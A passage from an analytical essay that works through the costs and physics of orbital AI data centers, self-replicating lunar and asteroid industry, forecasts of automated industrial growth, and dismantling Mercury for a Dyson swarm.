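which is the earlier radiator formula doubled for the second face and multiplied by the emissivity ε, the fraction of an ideal radiator's output that it achieves. Szondy gives AI1 110 square meters of double-sided radiator. With an emissivity of 0.9 and no heat coming in from outside, it sheds 120 kilowatts at about 320 kelvin, a little under 50 °C. Computer chips can run hotter than that, so heat would flow from them to the radiator without a refrigerator.

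To shed 250 kilowatts, the same radiator would have to reach about 385 kelvin (112 °C), which is too hot for most chips. AI1 therefore can't run its computers continuously at 250 kilowatts with this radiator unless it uses some of the power to pump heat from cool chips to hotter panels.

Infrared radiation from the Earth would warm the satellite slightly. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, radiator panels standing edge-on to both the Sun and the ground would absorb roughly 12 kilowatts of it and settle about 8 degrees hotter. Launching a million satellites wouldn't make cooling each one harder, since each radiates its heat into cold space separately.

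Heat therefore doesn't rule out the design, but the radiators needed to remove it add mass. If AI1's radiators weighed 5 kilograms per square meter, they would weigh 550 kilograms in total. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a 120-kilowatt satellite could weigh no more than 1,200 kilograms, including its solar panels, computers and thrusters.

### The price of free sunlight

SpaceX told the FCC that orbital data centers are the most efficient way to meet demand for AI computing because they run on "solar power with little operating and maintenance costs". A satellite has no electricity bill, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

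A recent Nvidia rack of 72 linked processors draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as AI1's payload, and analysts have put its price at around 3 million dollars. On Earth, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it for five years would use about 420,000 dollars of electricity. Free power would therefore save only 12 per cent of the combined cost of the chips and electricity, without counting the cost of launch.

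The launch cost depends on the price per kilogram and the satellite's weight. The table gives the cost of launching 120 kilowatts of computing on a satellite with SpaceX's ratio of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, and on one four times as heavy.

| Launch price per kilogram | 1.2-tonne satellite | 4.8-tonne satellite |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1.8 million | $7.2 million |
| $200 | $240,000 | $960,000 |
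| $50 | $60,000 | $240,000 |

Launching the lighter satellite costs less than five years of electricity if the launch price is below 350 dollars a kilogram. For the heavier one, the price has to fall below about 90 dollars. SpaceX has sold launches on its Falcon rockets for roughly 1,500 to 3,000 dollars a kilogram.

Google's researchers put the threshold launch price at about 200 dollars a kilogram. They estimated that the yearly launch cost per kilowatt would then be roughly comparable to the yearly cost of power per kilowatt for a data center on Earth. They thought launch prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s if they kept falling with experience as they have so far. That timeline relies on Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, flying very often. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) mentions a recent test in which the company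 caught a returning Starship at its Texas launchpad, a day after the booster exploded.

In SpaceX's own scenario, as Converge Digest describes it, the company would launch a million tonnes of satellites each year, adding 100 billion watts of computing. At 100 tonnes per rocket, that would take about 27 launches a day.

Even if launch were cheap, computing in orbit could cost more than on Earth because of the satellites themselves. A data center on Earth needs a building, cooling equipment and a grid connection, while a satellite needs solar arrays, radiators, lasers and thrusters that survive in space. Andrew McCalip, an engineer who published a cost model, estimated in early 2026 that a billion watts of computing in orbit would cost about 42 billion dollars, almost three times as much as on the ground. Starcloud, however, claimed in 2024 that power and cooling for a 40-megawatt data center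 would cost 8 million dollars over ten years in space and 167 million on Earth. Both totals leave out the chips, and the total for space includes only 5 million dollars for launch, which assumes that everything fits on one rocket. If that rocket carried 100 tonnes, the whole data center could weigh at most 2.5 kilograms per kilowatt, a quarter of what even SpaceX assumes.

The Earth also has plenty of idle sunlight. A panel in constant sun in orbit receives about seven times as much energy as the same panel in an average sunny place on the ground, where night, clouds and low sun reduce its output. But panels are among the cheapest parts of the system, so a company on Earth can make up the difference by buying seven times as many. It must also pay for land and batteries, and get permission to build.

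The best commercial argument for orbit may be that it avoids the wait for permission and grid connections on the ground. Tom's Hardware notes growing opposition to data centers, including SpaceX's own near the Mississippi-Tennessee border. If a $3 million rack becomes obsolete in five years, each year it waits for power wastes about $600,000, more than its electricity would cost over its lifetime. A company facing long delays on the ground could rationally pay extra to go to orbit if satellites were available sooner.

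### Broken chips and crowded orbits

In a data center on Earth, technicians replace failed parts. Meta reported that while it was training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a processor, about 9 per cent of the processors would have failed in a year at that rate, and only 62 per cent would still work after five years without repairs. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so this estimate overstates permanent failures. But launch vibration and radiation in orbit would cause additional failures.

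Radiation looks manageable for a mission of a few years. Google put its chips in a proton beam and found that the memory began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose the company expected a shielded chip to receive in five years. A beam test doesn't reproduce every condition in orbit, which is one reason to fly four of the chips.

If satellites last five years, an operator that wants to keep a million working has to replace 200,000 every year and dispose of the old ones. The FCC normally requires satellites in these orbits to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wants the option of moving some to higher orbits around the Earth or into orbit around the Sun, and the FCC put off deciding on that request.

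The collision rules suit small fleets better than one this large. Operators have to show that each satellite has less than a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object, and less than a one in 100 chance of being disabled by small debris before disposal. If a million satellites only just met those limits, about 1,000 would hit large objects and small debris would disable about 10,000 more. SpaceX expects to do far better. Its satellites would dodge whenever the chance of a collision exceeded one in 100,000, and it would test them at a low altitude before raising them. In March it reported that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive.

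SpaceX also argued that Starmind would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. That figure isn't very reassuring, because satellites on crossing orbits return to the same points several times a day at more than seven kilometers a second. A dead satellite can't steer out of the way, and at 950 kilometers it could stay in orbit for centuries. The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to require an analysis of cumulative collision risk, and to let large fleets grow only after the operator had shown good results with fewer satellites.

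The satellites would also interfere with astronomy. SpaceX aims to make them too faint to see with the naked eye, but the American Astronomical Society is also worried about their heat, which infrared telescopes would pick up. A radiator at 320 kelvin shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 microns, close to that of the glow Dyson suggested looking for around other stars. Starmind could make a profit without paying for the harm it does to others, so a profit alone would not show that the sunlight was worth collecting.

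### What success or failure would show

People chose these projects, mostly for profit, so the projects test only whether the resources are worth their cost to a human company, not whether machines would choose to expand.

Success would support the third premise over a small range, by showing that sunlight a thousand kilometers up can be worth the cost of collecting it, even when every panel and chip comes from Earth. It would not be evidence about the cost of mining an asteroid. The support would also be weaker if the plans succeeded because people objected to data centers on the ground, since machines that didn't have to ask for permission might find a desert cheaper.

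If these plans failed, that would be weak evidence against the forecast, because the main obstacles are prices that could change. Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes, or roughly 150 kilowatt-hours of fuel energy per kilogram of payload. At SpaceX's ratio of power to mass, a satellite would generate that much energy per kilogram in about two months. An orbital data center could therefore lose money even while generating much more energy than its launch used.

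When Musk announced the xAI merger, he also proposed a longer-term plan that would avoid launching satellites from the Earth. Factories on the Moon would build them from lunar material and throw them into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher. He thought the factories could add 500 to 1,000 trillion watts of AI satellites a year, between 26 and 53 times humanity's present power use, and wrote that this would harness a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power. At a steady 1,000 trillion watts a year, however, collecting 1 per cent of the Sun's output would take 3.8 billion years even if no satellite wore out, so doing it much sooner would require the factories to build more factories.

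## How fast machine industry could copy itself

Suppose rockets deliver a million tonnes of equipment to space every year, the rate in SpaceX's scenario, and someone lands a 100-tonne factory on the Moon that builds a copy of itself each year, as does every copy. After ten years, the rockets have delivered ten million tonnes, while the factories weigh only about 100,000 tonnes. The factories overtake the rockets in the eighteenth year. After 28 years, they weigh 27 billion tonnes, nearly a thousand times as much as everything the rockets have delivered.

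Launches could increase too, if industry on Earth kept growing. But lifting 27 billion tonnes on Starship would take roughly as much natural gas as the world now produces in 90 years.

Every forecast of industry on the scale of the Sun therefore relies on self-replicating industry. If the satellites from Musk's lunar factories started at 1,000 trillion watts and their total power doubled every year, they would collect 1 per cent of the Sun's output in 32 years rather than billions of years. The forecast depends on how long each doubling takes and how many doublings are possible before something runs out.

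### NASA's lunar factory

In summer 1980, a NASA study team sketched a factory of this kind for the Moon, taking von Neumann's logic as proof that self-copying was possible in principle. The starting equipment, or seed, would weigh about 100 tonnes. Robots would level the site and pave it with slabs of melted lunar rock. Others would dig up soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would use acid to separate it into useful elements. A fabrication section would turn the elements into parts, an assembly section would join the parts into machines, and a canopy of solar panels would power everything. Mobile robots directed by a central computer would make repairs.

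The team sized the equipment so that the factory could reproduce its own mass in a year. It would have to produce 11 kilograms of machinery every hour, day and night. The one-year figure is an untested design target, because nobody has built such a factory.

The team thought self-replication was worthwhile for jobs that need many similar products, would take too long by other means, and have raw materials and room on site. One example was a survey of the whole Moon by thousands of small rovers, which would take a few years instead of about a century. Solar collectors meet the same conditions. But the team conceded that the factory might work badly without a few people there to deal with unexpected faults.

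### How a few imported parts limit growth

The NASA team thought a lunar factory could make about 90 to 96 per cent of what it needed, a share known as its "closure". The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. This dependence would become serious as the factory grew, because it would need more and more of these imports.

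Suppose the factory makes 96 per cent of its own mass and imports the other 4 per cent, and that rockets can bring 1,000 tonnes a year. Growing from 100 tonnes to 200 takes 4 tonnes of imports. The requirement doubles every year along with the factory, and in the ninth year it reaches 1,024 tonnes. From then on, if S is the yearly shipment and f is the imported share, the industry can add at most

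S/f = 1,000/0.04 = 25,000 tonnes a year,

however much ore and sunlight it has. After 20 years it weighs about 326,000 tonnes. With full closure it would weigh 105 million.

Cutting the imported share from 4 to 0.4 per cent raises the ceiling tenfold, but an industry that doubles every year reaches the higher ceiling little more than three years later. Growth also stops once replacing worn imported parts takes the whole 1,000 tonnes imported each year. If the share stays at 4 per cent and imported parts last five years, that happens when the industry weighs 125,000 tonnes.

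Metzger and his colleagues built partial closure into their 2013 plan. People on Earth would remotely operate the first machines, about eight tonnes of them, to make crude versions of simple, heavy parts. Each generation of machines would make a wider range of parts than the one before, with electronics among the last. The industry would move on to the asteroid belt once it could make everything it needed. In their model, this takes about 20 years and requires landing 12 tonnes on the Moon, and it leaves about 156 tonnes of equipment there. Landing 41 tonnes would allow faster manufacturing and leave as much as 40,000 tonnes.

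This is a sensible answer to the import problem, because the imported share shrinks as the industry grows. But the schedule in the model is an assumption, and the last few per cent of imports are the hardest to replace. A machine that prints the most advanced chips weighs at least 150 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed, and depends on thousands of suppliers. A lunar industry could use simpler chips, but its computers would be larger or slower.

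### Forethought's three stages

An industrial economy on Earth already makes nearly all the machines in its own factories. It can't manufacture workers, so the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 estimate how fast industry would grow if machines did all the work.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier gain from AI systems directing human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving advice. They guess that individual workers could produce about twice as much and that better-run firms could produce about three times as much. People leaving office jobs might double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would increase physical output about tenfold. The gain happens only once because the supply of people is limited.

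Growth can continue once robots replace the workers. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how much faster it could double. The first starts with American factories, which produce goods worth about half their physical capital each year. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might cut to a year or less. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years, because the price applies only once the robot factory has been built. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the human engineers and managers whose pay is part of the price.

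They expect later doublings to be shorter, because industries usually cut their costs as they produce more. From published data on other industries, they judge that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that nine months. The series

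3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6

would fit infinitely many doublings into six years, so something else has to set the limit.

Davidson and Hadshar look for that limit in biology. They think robots could eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, because in good conditions rats can do so in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. They expect very small machines to dominate this final stage. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence, and closure is one reason to agree. A fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, while a self-replicating industry has to start from rock. Some bacteria can double in hours on sunlight and simple chemicals, but they can't make steel or transmit electricity.

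### What American industrial data imply

Comparing the value of factories with the value of what they make ignores the fact that a factory that makes cars or shampoo can't simply start making machine tools. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, addressed this in his essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out.

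The calculation is easiest to see in an economy with one product. Let a be the share of output that production uses up as materials, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, the rest becomes new equipment, and the economy grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d)/b.

If a and b are both 0.5 and d is 0.1, then g is 0.8 a year and output doubles about every ten months (ln 2/0.8 years). With 398 products, a, b and d become tables of numbers, and the calculation finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

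Binder assumes that machines can do every job but that production methods stay the same. The table shows how the doubling time lengthens as he adds each obstacle, both for factories that run around the clock with normal maintenance and for factories that never stop.

| Obstacle added | Doubling time with normal maintenance | Doubling time with no stops |
|---|---|---|
| None: labor is free | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
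| Industry must build the robots and computers | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Building and delivery take time | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would rise only from 0.9 to 1.5 years. Energy matters more. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would raise the 0.9-year doubling time to about a year and a half. A reader objected that four hours of storage wouldn't be enough, and Binder agreed.

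In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17 per cent of output instead of 1 per cent, and construction's share would rise from 5 to 20 per cent. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to this mix of industries, keeping people's consumption at its present level. In the model, energy production takes about four years to double, because power plants need a lot of equipment and the industries that could supply it start small. The next doubling takes about two years, because by then the economy has nearly the right mix. Breaking up shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

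In a simpler model from the same essay, the size of the seed matters little. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 per cent of national income each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1 per cent. This supports the case for a small seed in space, provided that the seed can grow as fast as industry on Earth.

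Binder also considers changing production methods, using only techniques that people have already used. An automated economy wouldn't need offices, and it could do without machines built to last for decades. If plentiful robots make labor cheap, older methods can also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more workers than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time with changes like these at four to eight months.

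Delays then become more important. If equipment would grow at rate κ with no delay, but each new piece starts work only after a time L, the actual growth rate satisfies

g = κ × e^(−gL).

With κ at 0.8 a year, a six-month delay raises the doubling time from 10 months to 14. Machines ten times as productive would double every month without the delay but every three and a half months with it, so the delay removes most of the improvement.

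These growth estimates depend heavily on the assumption that machines can do every job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that a few exceptions would make little difference. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short, by the same arithmetic as for imported parts. A 20-fold increase would transform life on Earth, but it is only a little over four doublings, and collecting 1 per cent of the Sun's output would have taken 32 in the earlier example. Binder expects someone to automate the remaining tasks by the time they become a limit. If he is wrong, industry could still grow very fast on Earth for a few years, but the forecast that it will spread through the solar system would fail.

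Chips might be another exception. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought the difficulty of making more advanced chips could slow everything else down, perhaps after the fourth doubling. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment that industry needs, and that starting more chip factories at once can make up for how long each takes to build. But he had not studied the chip industry in detail, and he acknowledged that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector in his tables.

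### The energy limit

However clever its designers are, an industry can't grow faster than its energy supply allows. The energy payback time, τ, is the time a power system takes to produce the energy that was needed to build it. Let P be the total power of all the systems in use. If all their energy goes into building more of them, then

dP/dt = P/τ, so P(t) = P(0) × e^(t/τ).

P doubles when e^(t/τ) equals 2, at t = τ × ln 2, or about 0.69τ. The doubling time is shorter than the payback time, τ, because new panels start helping to build others before they have generated as much energy as it took to make them. A ten-day payback time therefore allows doubling in about seven days at best. Present silicon panels have a payback time of about a year, which allows doubling in about eight months.

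Binder has designed a solar power system to find out how quickly one could generate the energy used to build it. Most of an ordinary panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, so he designed his to last a single year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square meter, with light-absorbing layers half a micron thick. Machines would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. The whole system, including a 1,000-kilometer power line and batteries made from iron ore, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

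The real doubling time would be longer than seven days, because machines also have to build the factories that make the panels. Counting the factories and the time each step takes, Binder estimates 16 days for this version and 9 to 23 days across the four versions he considers. Slow transport between the steps could stretch the range to about a month.

These figures apply to energy alone. Binder notes that robots and chips, which need longer supply chains and more complex manufacturing, might double more slowly. Parts of the power system are also unproven. Nobody yet makes panels of this type on a large scale, and tests of one battery material have lasted only hundreds of hours. Building 100 trillion watts of this design, about five times humanity's present power use, would also exhaust the known reserves of iodine and cesium. The result makes it hard to argue that energy alone would limit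 growth to one doubling a year, but it doesn't give the doubling time of a whole economy.

### From Earth to space

All the estimates from 2025 and 2026 describe industry on Earth, which could double many times before it had to leave. Binder's model passes 20 million robots about four years after full automation, if factories run around the clock. It would take about 22 more doublings to reach 10^14 robots, the number Davidson and Hadshar think could run on 5 per cent of the Earth's sunlight. Machines might move into space before then because it was cheaper or because rivals were moving there, but a lack of energy on Earth wouldn't force them to.

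Space has one large advantage for a growing industry, which is more sunlight. A solar panel in constant sunlight collects about seven times as much energy as one on the ground. It would therefore generate the energy used to make it in a seventh of the time, if it took the same energy to make and lasted as long. It would also need no batteries.

Vacuum suits some processes, such as laying down thin films of metal, but factories on Earth use air and water to wash parts, supply oxygen and carry away heat. In space, a plant that gives off a megawatt of heat at 300 kelvin needs about 2,200 square meters of ideal radiator. At 1,000 kelvin it needs only about 18, so furnaces would be easier to cool than electronics.

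Some raw materials are nearly absent from convenient places. About two-thirds of the mass of Binder's panel is plastic, which is mostly carbon. Lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so making 100 tonnes of plastic there would mean processing nearly a million tonnes of soil. A lunar factory would have to make its panels from glass, silicon and metal, which would probably make them heavier. Many asteroids farther from the Sun contain plenty of carbon but receive less light.

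Ore is a related problem, because hot water and other geological processes have concentrated many metals on Earth in ways that never happened on the Moon or most asteroids. Binder's tables suggest that this would be tolerable for common metals. If mining iron, gold, silver and some other ores took 20 times as much equipment, the doubling time would lengthen only from about ten and a half months to thirteen. Scarce metals are a bigger problem. Copper mines on Earth dig up about 200 tonnes of rock per tonne of copper. Lunar soil contains only about ten parts per million, so a tonne of copper would require 100,000 tonnes of soil. Motors can use aluminum instead if they are about 1.3 times as large, so a copper shortage needn't stop growth. Gold and silver may be harder to avoid in electronics. One of Binder's readers estimated that extracting the amounts people use now from common rock would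 cost more than the entire economy.

Repairing or replacing machines uses capacity that could otherwise go to growth. If a factory could double every year without losses, losing a quarter of its machines each year to abrasive lunar dust or radiation would lengthen the doubling time to about 19 months. If the machines lasted only 17 months on average, the factory could replace them but not grow.

If parts have to travel for two years between being made and being used, even the machines that could otherwise double every month would need about eight months to double. An industry can avoid this delay by making everything on one asteroid, but only if that asteroid contains every element it needs. Distance also rules out the remote control that Metzger's plan starts with. A signal takes under three seconds to reach the Moon and return, while many asteroids are tens of minutes away. Tolley, a regular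 contributor to Centauri Dreams, concludes that machines there would have to prospect, mine and process ore by themselves.

Tolley describes a plan by the company SpaceFab to send a one-tonne craft to a metal-rich asteroid, where it would collect iron and nickel with magnets, melt them, and make many of its own heavier tools. The company chose metals because water is relatively rare on most asteroids near the Earth. Tolley expects advanced chips to be a limit at first. He also notes that very cheap launches would make asteroids easier to reach, but sending raw materials up from Earth may then cost less than mining them in space, at least for building near the Earth, in which case asteroid metal would lose its first customers.

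People have very little experience making things from local material in space. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the Martian air. That showed one chemical process working on another planet, but a self-replicating factory would need hundreds of them to work together for years. These problems look more like reasons for a slower start and a longer doubling time than like physical barriers. But nobody has repeated Binder's analysis of the United States for the Moon, so we have little basis for giving a doubling time there in months or years.

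### How hard it is, and how likely

Epoch AI made a broader version of this complaint in July 2026. Forecasts of rapid technological change usually claim that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research, and that enough highly capable AIs could then build almost anything within a few years. Epoch AI finds the first claim quite plausible but objects that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might become and have rarely worked out how hard any particular technology is to build. Measures such as GDP don't settle this, because an economy a hundred times larger still might not have reached the stars.

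Its proposed remedy is exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. A researcher would define one technology precisely, specify how many AIs there are and what they can do, and then estimate the time and resources they would need. Binder's work on energy is the only public example Epoch AI could think of. A lunar seed factory would suit this method well. The researcher could list its parts, identify which ones lunar soil can supply, and estimate how long a given number of AI engineers would take to make the rest unnecessary.

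Epoch AI argues that a model of weaker systems is useful even if, as some people object, nobody can predict what a superintelligence would manage to build. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something in a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. But a finding that expert-level AIs would fail leaves open whether smarter ones would succeed.

Another objection is that Binder's analyses, even if their numbers are right, show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The person who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point. It is right about the calculations, which give the fastest growth an economy could sustain if machines could do all the work and their owners reinvested the output. The economists Trammell and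 Korinek also reach a conditional finding, that the growth rate would rise dramatically if production were fully automated.

Binder gives a political argument that an automated economy is likely. It could be built almost anywhere, the profits would be enormous, and a country that refused would fall behind one that didn't, so he expects that someone would eventually allow it. This is the same as the competitive argument for expansion, and an enforceable agreement to limit growth would defeat both.

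Demand could also slow growth. One of Binder's readers asked who would buy all the products, since the people who control the machines will want only so many cars. Other readers answered that rival powers could spend without limit on an arms race, or that someone might want to remake the world to fit an ideology. The first reader replied that these were special cases, not the normal course of an economy. Ordinary demand could still support a good deal of growth, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output. But a tenfold increase takes fewer than four doublings. Output would keep doubling long after that only if its owners, human or machine, wanted far more than comfort.

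## Taking a planet apart to surround the Sun with collectors

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that automated machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm in 31 years and 85 days. The paper is mostly about sending probes to other galaxies, with the swarm as the power supply. The calculation is exploratory engineering, and it assumes that people will learn to copy anything nature does, including self-replication, and that machines will be able to do any task people can do.

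Mercury is a large source of material close to the Sun. Sunlight there is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth, so each collector produces more power. Mercury also has almost no atmosphere, so an electromagnetic launcher could throw rock straight into space.

Most of the swarm would be very large, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square meter, the same as a sheet of iron half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect something lighter, a film about a thousandth of a millimeter thick on stiffer struts. In his talk *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls dismantling a planet the conservative assumption. A bolder one would be that better materials make it unnecessary.

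### The energy budget

Taking a planet apart means lifting every piece of it against the gravity of the rest. For a sphere of uniform density with mass M and radius R, this takes

E = 3GM²/(5R),

where G is the gravitational constant. For Mercury the answer is about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in 79 minutes. Dyson's figure for Jupiter is more than five million times as large.

Mercury receives only about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of the Sun's output, though, and at that rate the lifting alone would take about 330,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, and that only a tenth of the delivered energy lifts material. These losses raise the sunlight required by a factor of 30, to about 40 hours of the Sun's whole output or 10 million years of the light that falls on Mercury. To finish within decades, machines would have to power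 the work with collectors already orbiting the Sun.

The process starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power launchers that throw rock into space, where factories turn half of it into collectors. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a collector is working in the right orbit five years after its rock is launched.

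### The delay sets the pace

Lifting a kilogram from Mercury's surface takes about nine megajoules. On the stated assumptions, the first square kilometer of panels launches about a million tonnes of rock a year, enough for 134 square kilometers of collectors. A collector therefore takes less than three days to supply the energy for another like it. If energy were the only limit, the swarm could double every two days.

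The five-year wait prevents that. In the formula for growth with a delay, g = κ × e^(−gL), κ is 134 a year and the delay L is five years, so the growth rate g is about 0.98 a year and the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. Armstrong and Sandberg don't test how their result changes with their assumptions, but this can be done with a simple version of the loop that holds the lifting energy constant at nine megajoules per kilogram.

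| Change to the assumptions | Years until Mercury is gone |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Five times as much energy from each collector | 27 |
| A fifth as much energy from each collector | 50 |
| A seed of 100 square kilometers instead of one | 31 |
| A delay of one year | 10 |
| A delay of ten years | 63 |

Cutting the delay to a fifth saves 26 years, but multiplying the energy by five saves only nine. This version takes about five years longer than the published one. Keeping the lifting energy constant accounts for only about half a year of that. The reason for the rest is unclear because Armstrong and Sandberg print graphs but no equation. They say the details matter little as long as the feedback works, because with exponential growth the disassembly then takes only a few cycles.

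The calculation tracks only power and collectors. It assumes there are always enough excavators, launchers and refineries to use the power. People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year from the Earth. To remove most of Mercury in the last four years, as the calculation has it, the machines there would have to work several hundred million times faster, so they would have to multiply as quickly as the collectors do. A five-year delay is ample time to make a mirror, but it may be too short to build the mines and factories that make mirrors.

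Armstrong and Sandberg write that a major government could plausibly set up a small operation of this kind today, at great cost. That seems optimistic, since nobody has landed a working machine on Mercury. But later growth depends much more on full automation than on who lands the first equipment.

### Forty-eight doublings

People who discuss space governance have suggested a much faster schedule. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, so a seed of a billion kilograms must grow by a factor of 3.3 × 10^14 to match it. That takes just over 48 doublings, or four years at one doubling a month. The arithmetic is correct, and starting from a much smaller seed, such as the 100 tonnes of NASA's lunar factory, would add only about 13 months.

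The doubling time is much less likely to stay the same. Early doublings take place on a planet with plenty of room, ore and sunlight. Starting from one square kilometer, collectors would cover an area equal to Mercury's sunlit disc after about 24 doublings. A full swarm needs 55, and the last 31 depend on light that misses the planet.

During the last monthly doubling, machines would have to lift half of Mercury. This would take about 2 × 10^23 watts, which is less than a thousandth of the Sun's output but more than a million times the sunlight that Mercury receives. A half-finished swarm could easily supply that power. Getting rid of the heat would be harder. If the launchers turned 1 per cent of the power into heat, and the ground had to radiate it all away, Mercury's surface would reach more than 5,000 kelvin, nearly as hot as the Sun's.

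The rock could carry this heat away. The waste comes to about 35 kilojoules per kilogram launched that month, which would warm the rock by roughly 40 degrees. But this works only if the launcher is efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg allow nine times as much energy for processing and losses as for lifting, an average of about 49 megajoules per kilogram, which is several times the energy needed to vaporize rock. The refining would therefore have to happen in space, as they suggest, on machinery spread out enough to cool itself.

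Spreading the industry out slows deliveries, and half an orbit at Mercury's distance takes 44 days. If parts took three months to reach where they were needed, machines that could otherwise double every month would take about two and a half months to double.

The collectors would also get hotter as the swarm filled in. A flat black panel at Mercury's distance that radiates from both faces settles at about 530 kelvin. Once other panels surround the Sun, the panel's inner face receives about as much heat from them as it gives off, and its temperature rises to about 630 kelvin. Silicon solar cells work badly at either temperature. Mirrors stay cooler because they reflect most of the light, but the engines at their focus still need radiators. Making the mirrors would leave half of Mercury's mass. Even if that entire half became radiators, each kilogram would have to shed 2.3 kilowatts, more than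 twice what Hein expects of advanced designs, unless the mirrors also radiated some of the heat.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention some of these problems. They note that placing collectors gets harder as the orbits fill, and that the machines would have to cool the planet's core before taking it apart or find a use for its heat. But lifting material gets easier as the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens.

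### Stopping early

A full swarm is an odd target, because anyone with limited goals would get nearly all the practical benefit long before it was complete. The table uses the 3.92-kilogram collectors and, for human power use, the one-third efficiency.

| Swarm at Mercury's distance | Collector area (km²) | Collector mass (kg) | Doublings from 1 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies humanity's 2025 power use | 6,300 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 13 |
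| Catches 0.1% of the Sun's light | 4.2 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 45 |
| Catches 1% | 4.2 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 49 |
| Catches all of it | 4.2 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 55 |

A swarm of collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would deliver nearly seven billion times the power people use now. An agent would go further and dismantle a planet only if it had an open-ended goal or a rival.

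The builders of a partial swarm could also use asteroids instead of Mercury. If half of the asteroid belt's mass were suitable, it would make enough of these collectors to catch about 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres, the largest asteroid, takes about 0.13 megajoules, a seventieth of the energy needed on Mercury, and small bodies have much more surface for their mass from which to lose heat. But sunlight in the middle of the belt is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, and moving material from there to Mercury's distance from the Sun requires speed changes of about 24 kilometers a second, compared with 4.3 to escape from Mercury.

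With lighter collectors, builders could make a full swarm from Mercury's crust alone and leave the rest of the planet in place. The crust is about 35 kilometers thick and holds roughly 2 per cent of the planet's mass. If half of the crust were usable, it could supply a full swarm at 90 grams per square meter, slightly less than the weight of Binder's plastic solar panel.

*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, by Smith (2021), then an undergraduate at Edinburgh, proposes a far smaller project. Factories on Mars would build 5.5 billion satellites and launch them electromagnetically into orbit around the planet. The project could start by 2040 and, within 50 years of starting, would supply 18.35 trillion watts, the world's consumption in 2019. This works out at 3.3 kilowatts per satellite. The abstract also gives an efficiency of 0.74 to 2.77 per cent of the Sun's output. That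 can't be the share the swarm captures, because one per cent of the Sun's output would be 200 billion times the world's consumption.

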